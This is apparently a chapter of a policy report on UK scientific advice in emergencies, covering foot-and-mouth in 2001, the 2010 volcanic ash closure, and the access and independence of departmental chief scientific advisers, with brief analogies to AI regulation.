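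The Royal Society (2002) held an inquiry, led by the biologist Sir Brian Follett, into how to handle future outbreaks. It endorsed killing the animals on infected farms within 24 hours and those on farms classed as dangerous contacts within 48, but wanted emergency vaccination considered from the start of any outbreak as an alternative to more extensive culling. Vaccinated animals would be allowed to live and enter the food supply. The Society also wanted researchers to build and test models between epidemics, using a central database of farms and animal movements.

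Government advisers returned to the question in May 2025, after the disease had reappeared in Germany, Hungary and Slovakia. The minutes, *Precautionary SAGE on UK Preparedness for a Potential Foot-and-Mouth (FMD) Disease Outbreak* (2025), record high confidence in the targets of culling infected farms within 24 hours and dangerous contacts within 48, and a warning not to confuse this policy with contiguous culling. The advisers thus kept the part of the 2001 advice that vets and modellers had agreed on.

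### More advisers in more ministries

Some departments had been making their chief scientists redundant before 2001. According to Cullerne Bown, the government required them after the Phillips report to reinstate the post and to send King's office a science strategy every year. King said that foot-and-mouth gave him the "traction" in Cabinet to press for such changes.

Defra, the environment and farming department that replaced MAFF in June 2001, appointed Howard Dalton, a microbiologist from the University of Warwick, as chief scientific adviser at a senior grade. He set up an independent board that met in public to scrutinise the department's strategy. The Home Office chose Paul Wiles, a criminologist, though some people doubted his influence inside the department. The Department for Transport appointed the mathematician Frank Kelly in 2003, and the Department for International Development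 appointed the ecologist Gordon Conway in 2005. The Foreign Office had no chief scientific adviser until it appointed the chemist David Clary in 2009.

Departmental advisers spread more slowly than the new rules suggest. There were only a handful when the population biologist Sir John Beddington succeeded King in 2008, according to the journalist Beckie Smith. By the time he left in 2013, he had put one in every department. That coverage did not last, and by 2018 the housing department had gone six years without a permanent adviser. Beddington also created SAGE, so that a future GCSA would not have to assemble a science group from scratch during an emergency.

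### Who could check the modellers

King had better access than anyone who had advised on BSE, and he changed national policy in one meeting although he worked outside the responsible ministry. Before the outbreak, government vets had worried for two years about their readiness for one, but the Lessons to be Learned Inquiry found that nobody had passed these concerns to ministers.

Technical depth was the more serious problem. The Science Group had plenty of mathematical skill, but Donaldson wrote that he and his Pirbright colleague Paul Kitching, the group's foot-and-mouth specialists, were for long periods "spectators" to discussions between modellers. The contiguous cull went ahead despite their opposition. MAFF's chief scientist, David Shannon, said that a formally constituted advisory committee "would have looked very different".

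King was a chemist and could not easily audit an epidemic model in a few days. The vets could dispute its biology but could not quickly produce a competing forecast, so ministers had only the graph to rely on. Having four modelling teams gave some protection, but they used the same government records and belonged to a small field. *The model crisis* describes Roy Anderson and Neil Ferguson, of the Imperial team, modelling BSE in the 1990s, and Ferguson advised again during Covid-19. Ministers would be in a similar position if they had to rely on the few people able to interpret tests of an advanced AI model.

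King had no stake in MAFF's reputation, which made him more independent than the ministry's own scientists. But he announced the cull himself and kept defending it, so he was both the government's senior judge of the evidence and an advocate for the policy. Anyone on the Science Group who thought the cull was a mistake had to persuade King, who had proposed it.

Coordination was poor at first, because the government vets tended to work in isolation and MAFF had not consulted other departments when it wrote its national plan. Better links between scientists would not have solved every problem, though. The Science Group unanimously favoured vaccinating 200,000 cattle in Cumbria and letting them live, but the government dropped the idea after the farmers' union and the food industry objected.

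The dependence on a few modellers also continued after the epidemic. At the 2025 meeting, the experts said the government needed a new foot-and-mouth model to reflect changes in farming since 2001, and that building one would take three to five years. They left open whether the government also needed a dedicated modelling group.

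## The volcanic ash cloud, April 2010

When ash from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull drifted over Britain in April 2010, nobody in government could say how much of it an airliner could safely fly through. The companies that make jet engines held the scarce knowledge, as a few university modellers had in the foot-and-mouth epidemic nine years earlier. Most airports stayed shut until the regulator persuaded the manufacturers to accept a limit.

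Volcanic ash consists of tiny fragments of rock and glass that wear down the blades of an engine's compressor. In the combustion chamber the fragments melt, then harden on the turbine behind it and restrict the flow of air. In June 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines in an ash cloud near Java, and in December 1989 a KLM 747 lost all four over Alaska. Both crews restarted their engines and landed. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), Britain's independent regulator of aviation safety, knew of at least eight cases of ash damaging aircraft. One of its officials, Ray Elgy, told MPs that none had been fatal but that there had been "some very near misses", according to *Science and Technology Committee* (2010), a news report of the hearing.

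### Closing and reopening the sky

The volcano erupted from its flank from 20 March to 12 April, with little effect outside Iceland. A second eruption began at 01:15 on 14 April, under 200 metres of ice at the summit, according to Iceland's civil protection department (Almannavarnir, 2016). By evening the plume was nine to ten kilometres high, about where airliners cruise, and north-westerly winds were carrying ash towards Europe.

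The rule of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for aviation, was that pilots should avoid ash "regardless of ash concentration". This suited places with little traffic and room to fly round a plume. In April 2010 the ash settled, in still weather, over some of the busiest airspace in the world, and the CAA's chief executive, Andrew Haines (2010), said there was no space left to avoid it.

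Ash reached Scottish airspace early on Thursday 15 April. NATS, the company that runs British air traffic control, announced that from midday it would not handle commercial flights in contaminated air, and the CAA backed this with a formal notice to pilots. The international rule already determined the response, so nobody had to weigh the danger against the cost of a shutdown. Other European countries closed their airspace as the cloud reached them, using forecasts from the Met Office's Volcanic Ash Advisory Centre in London, one of nine such centres in the world.

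The CAA's *A history of ash and aviation* describes the next five days. On Friday the regulator began a series of conference calls with almost 100 organisations to find out whether aircraft could tolerate a small amount of ash. On Saturday the weather had not moved, and an operator in Penzance found ash on an aircraft after it landed. On Sunday the engine makers asked for more data before they would agree to any limit. On Monday European transport ministers agreed to divide airspace into three bands by the amount of ash, but the manufacturers still disagreed about what the limit should be.

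On Tuesday 20 April the CAA's board held an emergency meeting at 17:30 and set the limit at 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air. Nine engine manufacturers publicly supported the new limit. Most British airspace reopened at 22:00, five days and ten hours after the closure began, though some no-fly zones remained. NATS's *Volcanic incident updates made in April 2010* (2010) reports that traffic was at nearly 80% of normal by Thursday afternoon.

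Airlines cancelled more than 100,000 flights and lost $1.7 billion in revenue, according to Bloomberg (2014), which used figures from Eurocontrol, the European airspace manager. On the worst day, 80% of flights did not take place. The University of Reading (2013) put the number of people directly affected at more than ten million, while an Institution of Mechanical Engineers report by Smith, Brown and colleagues (2010) put the number stranded at five million.

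### Two milligrams

Two milligrams of ash weighs about as much as thirty grains of table salt, but an engine takes in a lot of air. If an engine's core drew in 100 cubic metres a second, at 2 milligrams per cubic metre it would take in 0.2 grams of ash a second, or 720 grams an hour. At 4 milligrams per cubic metre, it would take in the same amount in half an hour. The time an aircraft spends in the ash therefore matters as well as the concentration, and later versions of the rules allowed for both.

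To set a limit, the CAA needed to know how much ash was in the air and how much an engine could withstand. The Met Office forecast the cloud's movement with a computer model it had developed after the Chernobyl accident. Six ground-based lasers detected ash overhead. The Met Office's research aircraft was reportedly being refitted, but a smaller Dornier flew with instruments aboard. On Sunday a British Airways 747 without passengers flew from Heathrow to Cardiff along a route the Dornier had just flown, and engineers inspected its engines before and after. The CAA (2010) said this flight, unlike the airlines' other tests, allowed it to relate ash density to damage.

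A few flights through thin ash could not show what concentration was dangerous, so the CAA relied on the manufacturers, who had decades of engineering data from engine tests and past encounters with ash. Rolls-Royce drew up a "Safe-to-Fly" chart, which plotted known engine encounters with ash by concentration. The chart helped the industry decide how to use the Met Office's forecasts.

The Ghub's *COV6 Ash Forum Summary*, a record of a scientists' meeting held a few weeks after the closure, notes that volcanologists had repeatedly pressed airlines and manufacturers for a numerical threshold, most recently at workshops in Paris in 2008 and in Chile in March 2010. In a talk reported by BTNews (2011), the aviation journalist David Learmount said that manufacturers feared lawyers would hold any stated safe level against them, and that British Airways and Rolls-Royce "wouldn't talk during the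 event". He added that nobody had logged British Airways' experience of flying near volcanoes, so the CAA could hardly have based a policy on it.

The single limit lasted less than a month. From 17 May the CAA used three.

| Ash per cubic metre of air | Rule from 17 May 2010 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 to 2 milligrams | Airlines may fly, with enhanced procedures such as extra inspections |
| 2 to 4 milligrams | Airlines may fly for a limited time |
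| Above 4 milligrams | No flights |

The regulator still uses these figures. Before an airline can fly in the middle band, the CAA must now accept its safety case, a documented argument that the airline can manage the risk.

### Who knew, who advised and who decided

Knowledge and authority sat in different places throughout the week.

| Body | What it knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Engine manufacturers | How engines respond to ash | Supplied data and agreed to a limit on 20 April |
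| Airlines | The state of their engines after test flights | Flew tests and pressed publicly for reopening |
| Met Office | Where the ash was going | Forecast the cloud |
| British Geological Survey | How the volcano was behaving | Advised the government daily from 14 April |
| CAA | Safety regulation | Ran the talks and set the limit |
| SAGE, under the GCSA | The combined view of government and university scientists | Advised the Cabinet Office |
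| Department for Transport | What the CAA told it | Briefed ministers and dealt with other countries |

The CAA took the formal decision, but two months later a transport minister told MPs that the new guidance reflected tolerance levels "as determined by the engine manufacturers" (Parallel Parliament, *Volcanic Ash (Impact on Aviation) Debate*, 2010). The two accounts are compatible, because the board could have chosen another number but had no evidence of its own to defend a limit that the manufacturers rejected.

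SAGE had a smaller part. The GCSA, Sir John Beddington, chaired the group, which included the Geological Survey and the Met Office. Lancaster University's *SAGE* entry for one of its members is dated 16 April, the day after the closure, though that does not establish when the group first met. The CAA's day-by-day account of how it reached the new limit does not mention SAGE. The group was more useful for assessing what the volcano might do next, and VMSG (2010), a newsletter for volcanologists, described it working on this with Icelandic colleagues.

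The transport department's chief scientific adviser, Brian Collins, also rarely appears in accounts of that week. He told MPs in November 2010 that individual parts of government had been prepared, but that the disruption had shown that departments needed to work together. In evidence summarised by SASIG (2010), a group of local councils concerned with aviation, the Transport Secretary at the time, Lord Adonis, defended his department's part. He said that preparing for ash had been the regulator's job and "clearly" not ministers'. He conceded that nobody had done any contingency planning.

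The Transport Secretary later asked Beddington, rather than the department's own adviser, to lead a Volcanic Ash Science Review Group on using measurements of the ash to improve the forecasts. In September 2011 an opposition MP asked the government when it would fill the department's chief scientific adviser post, which was by then vacant.

### The risk that dropped off the list

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published its report on scientific advice in emergencies on 2 March 2011. Its case studies were the ash cloud, the 2009 flu pandemic, cyber attack, and space weather (solar storms that can damage power grids and satellites). Its harshest criticism on ash concerned the period before the eruption. In 2009 the Cabinet Office had dropped the risk of a natural hazard disrupting aviation from the National Risk Assessment, the classified document behind the National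 Risk Register. The UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2011) called the episode a "stark example" of the lack of scientific input into risk assessment.

Earth scientists had expected an eruption of this kind. Sue Loughlin, head of volcanology at the British Geological Survey, told the MPs that it had not particularly surprised her colleagues, "but somehow that message hadn't got through to Government". In a debate on the report, the committee's chair, Andrew Miller, said he could not find anybody who admitted responsibility for removing the risk (Parallel Parliament, *All 2 Westminster Hall debates in the Commons on 15th Sep 2011*, 2011). He also recalled that, years earlier, a Royal Navy helicopter pilot had refused to fly closer to the erupting volcano on Montserrat because dust in the engines would bring the aircraft down. So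 the armed forces had long known about the problem, but nobody had told the emergency planners.

A later estimate makes the omission look worse. The Department for Transport now cites research that gives a 20% chance, in any ten years, of an eruption that sends an ash plume over northern Europe. That is about 10% over five years, the period the assessment covered, and far above the register's present cut-off. The estimate had the benefit of hindsight, and not every plume would ground aircraft for days, but the hazard was large enough that putting it on the list should not have been a difficult decision.

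Beddington accepted the criticism. The BBC's report *Emergency plans 'need scientists'* quotes him as saying that ash should have been on the register and that "we failed to predict it was a likely event". He had no formal role in deciding what went into the assessment, which partly excused him but worried the MPs more than the error itself. They recommended that the government not sign off the assessment until the GCSA was satisfied with its science, and that a new independent scientific committee review it. They also repeated an old request to move GO-Science into the Cabinet Office.

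The committee thought SAGE useful but "unnecessarily secretive". Outsiders could not easily find out who its members were, some members felt unable to speak to the media, and its independence from government was unclear. The MPs were also troubled that the advice came late, and concluded that the government treated science as "something to reach for once an emergency happens". They wanted officials to identify likely SAGE members in advance for every risk on the register.

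The government replied on 17 May 2011 and accepted most of this, though GO-Science did not move to the Cabinet Office. By September, according to the Cabinet Office minister Francis Maude, Beddington had the draft of the 2011 assessment to scrutinise, an independent scientific advice group was to be ready for the 2012 edition, and officials had published the membership, minutes and main papers of SAGE's first three activations. Volcanoes had returned to the assessment as two risks, an ash-rich eruption and a rarer one that releases toxic gas. The government later issued its *Enhanced SAGE Guidance*, which set rules on membership, transparency and the handling of sensitive information.

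These changes gave the GCSA more influence over which risks the government recognises, but did less for departmental advisers. The committee's opposition supporters asked how departmental advisers would lead preparations for emergencies, and Maude's reply dealt only with the GCSA.

Secrecy was harder to fix. In May 2020, Research Professional News reprinted its 2011 article in *Concerns over lack of transparency in UK science advice during emergencies* because MPs and journalists were making the same complaint about SAGE again. During the ash crisis, even forecasts had been secret. According to the new Transport Secretary's June 2010 speech, also published by PACTS, a transport safety council that advises Parliament, the minister's first official decision that May was to declassify the Met Office's five-day forecasts of ash concentration, which airlines had been trying to plan their schedules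 without.

### Cyber attack, where the experts were behind a fence

Cyber attack was the only one of the four cases in which the harm would be deliberate, and the MPs could not see all the evidence because much of it was classified. Miller pointed to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment programme. It had shown that an organised attack on critical machinery could succeed, and other attackers could copy it.

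The government's best expertise was at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Many other specialists worked in universities and technology companies. UK Parliament's *Cyber security* (2010) records that the committee took evidence from both, including from Ross Anderson, a professor of security engineering at Cambridge, and Robert Hayes of Microsoft. Miller told the Commons that one academic witness, whose work the governing party had used in opposition, did not want security clearance. The committee recommended that the government ensure clearance requirements did not deter academics from advising it.

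Some of the reluctance is understandable, because researchers make their careers by publishing and a cleared adviser may learn things that they can never write about. Ministers can then get advice only from those willing to accept these terms, who may not be the best informed or the most critical.

Private firms ran much of the infrastructure that attackers might target, and they knew most about its weaknesses. The government had set up an Office of Cyber Security and Information Assurance to coordinate the defence, but the committee asked the government to clarify the office's powers and funding. Stephen Mosley, an MP on the committee, wanted to know whether the office could oblige companies to protect themselves. In the debate, Maude spoke of encouraging companies. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Cyber Security in the UK* (2011) noted that responsibility for cyber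 security had moved to the Cabinet Office in May 2011, and expressed the hope that the next strategy would settle the remaining questions.

The ash cloud had been easier in this respect. The engine data were commercial, but the ash and the airport closures were public knowledge. Airlines losing millions of pounds a day also had every reason to press for an answer, whereas a company with a weakness in its computers has reason to keep quiet about it.

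### A good week's work or a lucky one

Lord Adonis and the CAA could make a strong case for the response. The CAA started with a rule that allowed no ash, and in five days it got almost 100 organisations in several countries to agree on a limit. No airliner crashed. The regulator was also willing to enforce the limit against the industry. Airports in Scotland and Northern Ireland closed again in early May, when the ash exceeded it. When Grímsvötn, another Icelandic volcano, erupted in May 2011, airlines and regulators already had the zones and procedures, and the disruption lasted only a few days.

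The scientists at the forum in June were less impressed. They recorded that regulators had relaxed the ban after test flights and "because of the pressure of the airlines". Some operators had claimed from the start that there was no risk. Five days was too short for engine research that could justify a new limit, so most of the evidence for it must have existed before the eruption. Manufacturers became willing to endorse a specific figure that week, in large part because of pressure from a grounded industry. That pressure was arguably useful, since it produced a figure after years of polite requests had failed, but there is still reason to be uneasy about a safety limit set in those conditions.

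The role of luck is harder to judge. BBC News (2010) reported early measurements suggesting that the plume had held at most 0.4 milligrams of ash per cubic metre over the previous four days, a fifth of the new limit. If that was typical, aircraft flying in the days after the reopening met far less ash than the limit allowed, so their safe return was weak evidence that 2 milligrams was safe. The measurements also support the airlines' complaint that much of the closure was unnecessary, although nobody could have known this on 15 April.

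The Rolls-Royce chart also contained a large error, which the company's own engineers found. It placed the engine failures of 1982 and 1989 at about 2,000 milligrams per cubic metre, a thousand times the limit. Later work on the engine parts, the ash clouds and what the crews could see put the figure nearer 200, and slides by Rolls-Royce (2013) show the revised chart. The limit still held, but the margin was a hundredfold instead of a thousandfold. A tenfold mistake in the other direction would have kept airports shut needlessly, and with a smaller margin this one could have been dangerous.

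### The four tests and the industry's data

Access to ministers was good once the crisis had begun. The CAA met the Transport Secretary on the second day and kept in regular contact, and the GCSA could speak for science in COBR. Access had been poor before the eruption, because the volcanologists had no reliable route into risk planning and the GCSA had no say over the list of risks.

The CAA's independence is harder to judge, because it did not answer to the airlines but could not set an ash limit without help from the companies it regulated. Two things protected it. The engine makers, who held the data and would share the blame for a crash, erred towards caution, while the airlines, which bore most of the cost of the closure, pushed for flights to resume. Flights were also banned by default, so delay cost the industry money. Regulators of advanced AI may have neither protection. One company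 usually builds the model, sells it and runs most of the tests on it, and if customers can keep using it while regulators wait for evidence, the company loses nothing by being slow to provide it.

The official system had depth in forecasting and volcanology. The National Centre for Atmospheric Science ran a second forecasting model alongside the Met Office's, as the engineer Eric Gillies explained in the Science Media Centre's *further reaction to Icelandic volcano*. Scientists could check both models within hours using measurements from lasers and aircraft. Foot-and-mouth modellers in 2001 had nothing comparable. But there was no second opinion on engines. Neither Collins nor Beddington could have produced one in a week, and no other public body had the test results.

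Coordination with the specialists was largely improvised. The CAA set up its conference calls after the airports had closed. A month earlier, in Chile, scientists had asked for a threshold, but they could not make the manufacturers provide one. A departmental adviser might have helped at that point by noticing that the whole response to an ash cloud depended on an unpublished number and asking the minister to demand it.

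The dependence has continued since the crisis. In October 2024 Rory Clarkson, a Rolls-Royce engineer, presented the latest guidance on ash and engines to ICAO's meteorology experts. On the title page of *Jet Engines and Volcanic Ash* (Clarkson 2024), Rolls-Royce states that it offers the information in good faith and without warranty.

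## What Parliament found about advisers' access and independence

In 2011, a few months after MPs reported on the ash cloud, the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee began an inquiry into the role of departmental chief scientific advisers. It wanted to know how often the advisers saw ministers, and whether they were consulted before a decision or only afterwards.

### The 2011 scorecard

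The Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE) lobbies for British research and has about a hundred member organisations, including universities and companies. In written evidence to the peers, CaSE (2011) drew on a scorecard it had compiled on 15 departments. Much of the information came from parliamentary questions that Lord Willis, a Liberal Democrat peer, had put to the government that June.

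CaSE gave each department up to six stars, one each for an adviser from outside the civil service, relevant expertise, a published record of meetings with ministers, a scientific advisory committee to support the adviser, a seat on the management board, and control of the research budget. Three departments gave their adviser a board seat, and five gave theirs control of the budget. Nine would not say exactly how often the adviser had met the responsible minister in the past year. Four posts were vacant. *Influence wielded by chief scientific advisers 'varies hugely'* (Jump, 2011) reports that six departments did well on at least half the questions.

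CaSE (2012) later updated the scores to October of that year.

| Stars out of six | Departments |
|---|---|
| 5 | Environment, Food and Rural Affairs; Health |
| 4 | International Development; Energy and Climate Change; Home Office |
| 3 | Defence; Work and Pensions; Transport |
| 2 | Business; Communities and Local Government; Foreign Office; Education |
| 1 | Treasury; Justice |
| 0 | Culture, Media and Sport |

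Eight departments now had three stars or more, probably because Transport and Defence had filled their vacancies. The Treasury's adviser was a labour economist who also served as its director of public spending. The culture department had given the work to a head of analysis, two grades below its previous adviser.

CaSE said it was rating the post, not the person, and the stars are a rough guide even to the post. The work and pensions adviser had 68 meetings with ministers in a year, far more than any other adviser with a published figure. But he also ran the department's health and wellbeing directorate, so many of those meetings may have had nothing to do with scientific advice. The health department came joint top in the ratings, although its adviser was also the Chief Medical Officer and Lord Willis asked how she could challenge policies that she led.

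The environment department, the other leader, cut its research budget by 15%, according to Willis. In a briefing for peers, CaSE listed it among eight departments that cut research more deeply than their overall spending, and suggested that stronger advisers might have prevented such cuts. The environment department already had one of the strongest posts in Whitehall, so its cuts do not support that suggestion.

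### Consulted late or not at all

The Lords committee reported on 29 February 2012. Its chairman, the zoologist Lord Krebs, had helped bring the foot-and-mouth modellers together in 2001. In UK Parliament's *Strengthening the role of Chief Scientific Advisers* (2012), the committee concluded that overall the system had "much to commend it". But several witnesses said officials had left them out of decisions that depended on science or engineering.

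The Register's *Stop snubbing top scientists' advice, Lords tell MPs* (2012) quotes evidence from Paul Wiles, the former Home Office adviser, about the government's plan for a national identity card: "The first I heard about ID cards was on the Today programme", the BBC's morning radio news. These cards depend on biometrics such as fingerprints, and every biometric system sometimes rejects the right person or accepts the wrong one. Wiles could have told ministers how often these errors were likely to happen before they announced the policy.

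Brian Collins, who had advised both the business and transport departments, could not reach the people deciding policy on offshore wind farms, so he gave them no engineering advice. Another adviser could not recall ever meeting her Secretary of State, according to Hansard's *Grand Committee* (2012), the record of the Lords debate on the report.

Wiles's successor, the statistician Bernard Silverman, had a similar experience when the Home Office decided in 2010 to close the Forensic Science Service, the state crime laboratory. He told MPs that he had learned of the decision a couple of weeks before the announcement and that officials had sworn him to secrecy. In the year from June 2010 he met the Home Secretary twice and the minister for crime and security seven times, and his department received four stars out of six.

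Silverman had access to the minister, but it did not help him on the laboratory. An adviser can use a right to see the minister only if they know a decision is coming, and Wiles, Silverman and Collins either did not know in time or were not in the relevant discussions. The same could easily happen with AI if a department agreed to buy or promote a system before its adviser had heard of it.

### What the peers asked for

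The committee made 19 recommendations. It wanted every department to recruit its adviser from outside the civil service, for at least three days a week, on a renewable three-year term. Advisers would hold the grade of director general or permanent secretary, see ministers directly, sit on the departmental board, and have a budget for commissioning evidence. The GCSA would assess them every year.

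The peers also wanted advisers in the "sign-off chain" for submissions, the papers in which officials set out a choice for a minister and recommend an answer. Officials cannot easily forget to consult an adviser who has to approve a submission before it reaches the minister. Of the peers' proposals, this one most directly addressed what had happened to Wiles.

The UK government replied to the report in May 2012. Krebs said the government had accepted only eight recommendations unequivocally and had rejected those on outside recruitment, grade and board seats. Krebs then met Sir Bob Kerslake, the head of the civil service, who wrote a more accommodating letter six days before the Lords debated the report that October.

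The government's spokesman in the debate said that departments would normally advertise the posts externally, but could not bar internal candidates from a fair competition. Whitehall had lost so many senior jobs that the government could no longer expect every adviser to be a director general, so it set a minimum of director, one grade lower. It did not hold the culture department to that minimum and let the department's head of analysis join the network of deputy advisers. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser would contribute to advisers' performance reviews. The spokesman expected advisers to have regular contact with ministers but pointed out that "not even Permanent Secretaries have access on demand".

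The government spokesman defended the refusal of board seats by saying that boards met too rarely and did not handle day-to-day policy. Lord May, the former GCSA who had written the 1997 guidelines, interrupted to call this "a typical Civil Service response". May had reason to be suspicious, but the government's point was fair. If a board discusses identity cards only after the policy is settled, a seat on it gives an adviser status but little warning. The spokesman's answer on submissions was weaker. He said advisers who felt left out should raise it with the permanent secretary and the GCSA, which again assumes they know they were left out.

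Some critics thought the peers were asking for the wrong thing. Research Professional News' *Chief scientists are not superheroes* (2013) argued that the committee had imagined a "heroic individual" who could keep science apart from politics, and that giving such a person special influence would politicise the advice and make the government less accountable. May supported the report but gave an example of an adviser with that kind of influence. Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's wartime adviser, had excellent access and by 1942 was the only scientist the Cabinet heard from. He overestimated the effect of bombing German cities. Scientists who checked his figures at the time put the error at a factor of five or six, and post-war estimates put it nearer ten. Better access for one adviser makes such checking more necessary, and May's remedy was the method of Lindemann's rival Henry Tizard, who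 had put together a committee of real experts before recommending radar.

### Three departments in January 2025

Nearly 13 years after the Lords report, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned advisers from the three departments that spend most on research, and then the GCSA, Dame Angela McLean. The transcript is *Government Chief Scientific Adviser and departmental Chief Scientific Advisers* (2025). The chair, Chi Onwurah, asked each adviser whether they could see ministers when they wanted to, and when they had last done so.

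Lucy Chappell, a professor of obstetrics who works four days a week as the health department's chief scientific adviser, saw her ministers "very regularly" and had met the Health Secretary the week before. She was also a director general with 370 staff, and ran the National Institute for Health and Care Research, which spends most of the department's £2 billion research budget. Ministers therefore had many reasons to talk to her besides getting scientific advice.

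Chris Johnson, the science department's adviser, had met the science minister, Lord Vallance, four days earlier. He had been in post for seven months, with a small team and no large budget. He was proudest of his work after the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, when a faulty security software update disabled computers around the world. The failure looked like a cyber-attack but was not, so a response plan written only for attacks might not have applied. Johnson's department worked with the intelligence agencies and the Cabinet Office on a response that does not depend on first deciding which kind of failure has occurred. An AI system that misbehaves could cause the same confusion about which officials are responsible.

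The Ministry of Defence had no chief scientific adviser. While it recruited one, Tamsin Mather, a university scientist, was covering half the job in two days a week, less than the three-day minimum the peers had proposed for a permanent adviser. She started on 1 October. Nearly four months later, she told the MPs, "I have not asked to see a Minister yet", and no minister had seen her.

During those months, the government was conducting a strategic defence review and reorganising the ministry. Mather said she had spent much of her time making sure that the new structure had a place for science. Nick Joad, the ministry's director of defence science and technology, had contributed a paper to the review and given evidence to the reviewers. The scientists could therefore be heard, but through a permanent official rather than the outsider whose job was to challenge the department.

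The defence adviser has real power when the post is filled. The adviser is responsible for a research budget of about £500 million, although CaSE had warned in 2012 that the post would lose control of its budget when the ministry lowered the post's grade. Mather said that the adviser and an expert committee had stopped a purchase called Morpheus because it would not have delivered what the armed forces needed. The ministry also had about 60 scientific advisers across its commands. A temporary, part-time adviser formally has the same powers and resources, but is less likely to challenge a purchase.

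The Treasury still had no scientist in the post. McLean told the MPs that its director general for growth acted as chief scientific adviser, and was mainly useful for helping the other advisers understand how to deal with the Treasury. Onwurah asked whether the director general did this instead of giving the Treasury scientific advice, and McLean agreed. McLean valued the arrangement, which probably helps departments win money for research. But the ministry with the most influence over other departments' spending has nobody whose main task is to question its use of science.

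Reporting lines varied too. Chappell reported to the Chief Medical Officer, who was then also acting permanent secretary, and Johnson to the government's national technology adviser. McLean, who manages none of the departmental advisers, described a "dotted line" from each of them to her and said "I view them as mine". In her experience, government worked extremely well within departments and less well across them. Partly for that reason, she had placed one or two advisers on each of the boards that ran the government's five cross-departmental "missions". Johnson, a software engineer, was on the health board.

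### "Licensed dissident" or "critical friend"

Earlier guidance had called the departmental adviser a "licensed dissident". Onwurah disliked the phrase because she thought science should be part of the system, not outside it. Johnson was also "slightly uncomfortable" with it, and said that British science was strong because researchers could disagree and still work together. Mather said that the defence ministry preferred "critical friend". She insisted that the challenge was vital whatever people called it, and that advisers sometimes had to give uncomfortable advice in a friendly way. Chappell agreed.

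Their preference makes sense because advisers need officials to send them drafts and invite them to meetings, and officials avoid colleagues who start out as opponents. Mather also pointed out that advisers on secondment have a career elsewhere, which makes it easier for them to ask awkward questions.

Still, dropping the older phrase loses something, because "licensed" meant that the department had agreed in advance to tolerate dissent, whereas a friend may let a point go for the sake of the friendship. Southwood's working party on BSE let a point go because it expected the ministry to refuse. A public hearing is also a poor place to find out whether advisers hold back. When an MP asked the three departments for a yes or no on whether science advice was informing their budgets, they all said yes.

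### The dismissal of David Nutt

The best-known clash in recent decades between a British government and a scientific adviser involved David Nutt, a professor who studies the effect of drugs on the brain. He was not a chief scientific adviser, but chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which advises the government on how harmful drugs are and how the law should classify them. Early in 2009 the government moved cannabis from class C to class B, which carries heavier penalties, against the council's advice. Nutt continued to argue in public that cannabis did less harm than alcohol or tobacco. That October the Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed him, saying he could not advise the government and campaign against its policy at the same time.

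Several members of the council resigned in protest. In Science in Parliament (2010), Lord Rea wrote that the "summary dismissal" had come during a welcome period of growing cooperation between scientists and government.

The UK government responded with its *Principles of scientific advice to government*, published in March 2010. The principles state that independent advisers should be free from political interference, may publish their research, and may speak publicly about their advice even when it appears to contradict policy, subject to normal confidentiality. Ministers should not criticise or reject advice before its publication. A minister inclined to reject a committee's advice should normally meet its chair first, and the government should explain its reasons publicly. If advisers have to sign non-disclosure agreements, for example on national security grounds, the government should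 acknowledge this openly and review the agreements regularly.

Under these rules Nutt would have had a much better case. He might still have lost, because the rules also say that the government and its advisers should not act "to undermine mutual trust", a phrase they do not define. A Home Secretary could argue that a chairman who attacks the law in public has done that.

The principles also exclude departmental chief scientific advisers, because they cover outside experts and leave employed advisers and other civil servants to their own professional codes. Nutt was an unpaid chairman with a university job, so he owed the Home Office honest advice but not a civil servant's discretion. A chief scientific adviser is a civil servant for the length of the appointment, even if they still do research one day a week. Under the Civil Service Code, the adviser is expected to disagree inside the department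 and then leave ministers to defend their decision. In return, the adviser sees drafts and attends meetings that an outside chairman would not know about. Outside experts who think a department has broken the principles should complain to its chief scientific adviser, even though the principles do not protect that adviser.

Lord Jenkin told the 2012 debate about evidence that David MacKay, a Cambridge physicist and the energy department's adviser, gave to a Lords inquiry on nuclear research. MacKay had asked Jenkin beforehand what the committee wanted, and Jenkin had asked for MacKay's own views, not those of his permanent secretary. The views MacKay gave differed noticeably from the evidence of an official who had appeared earlier. The official complained that MacKay had made him look foolish, and the permanent secretary reprimanded MacKay for speaking out of turn.

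This is Jenkin's account, and the permanent secretary might have told it differently, but it fits what MacKay told the Lords inquiry on advisers. He said he had once spoken very freely in public, and now kept his frankest views for the department because "I do my job best if I retain the confidence of ministers". He added that people in the department listened to him. He may well have changed more policy that way than by speaking out, though nobody outside the department could check.

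The peers had asked for a protocol on what an adviser should do when ministers go against the science. The government refused, saying evidence from current and former advisers suggested disagreement was not a significant problem. That evidence was weak, because an adviser who has kept a dispute private to preserve ministers' confidence is unlikely to describe it to a parliamentary committee.

### The 2025 rules and the record

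The government updated its guidance on chief scientific advisers in March 2025, two months after the Commons hearing. By then it had adopted part of what the peers wanted.

| Subject | What the peers asked for in 2012 | The government's answer in 2012 | Written rules in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Outsiders only | Advertise externally by default | Always advertise externally; appoint serving officials only exceptionally |
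| Grade | Director general or above | Director or above | Director or director general |
| Ministers | Direct access | Regular contact, not on demand | Adviser advises ministers directly |
| Departmental board | A seat for every adviser | No | Adviser answers to the board for the research plan |
| Performance | Yearly assessment by the GCSA | GCSA contributes to reviews | GCSA contributes to reviews |
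| Disagreement | A protocol for advisers | No; existing codes are enough | Raise it inside the department, then with the GCSA |

The clearest progress is on recruitment. In 2011 four of the sitting advisers were civil servants whom departments had appointed from within, whereas at the 2025 hearing Chappell and Mather were both on secondment from outside. The Treasury is still an exception to the rule of recruiting from outside, since its adviser is one of its own senior officials.

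The record on access is less reassuring, because the usefulness of the written right depends on the adviser and the department. Chappell had a large staff, a large budget and a Health Secretary who needed her, while Mather had two days a week for the role. In four months, ministers did not send for Mather and she did not ask to see them, though either could have done so. No MP suggested that anyone had broken a rule.

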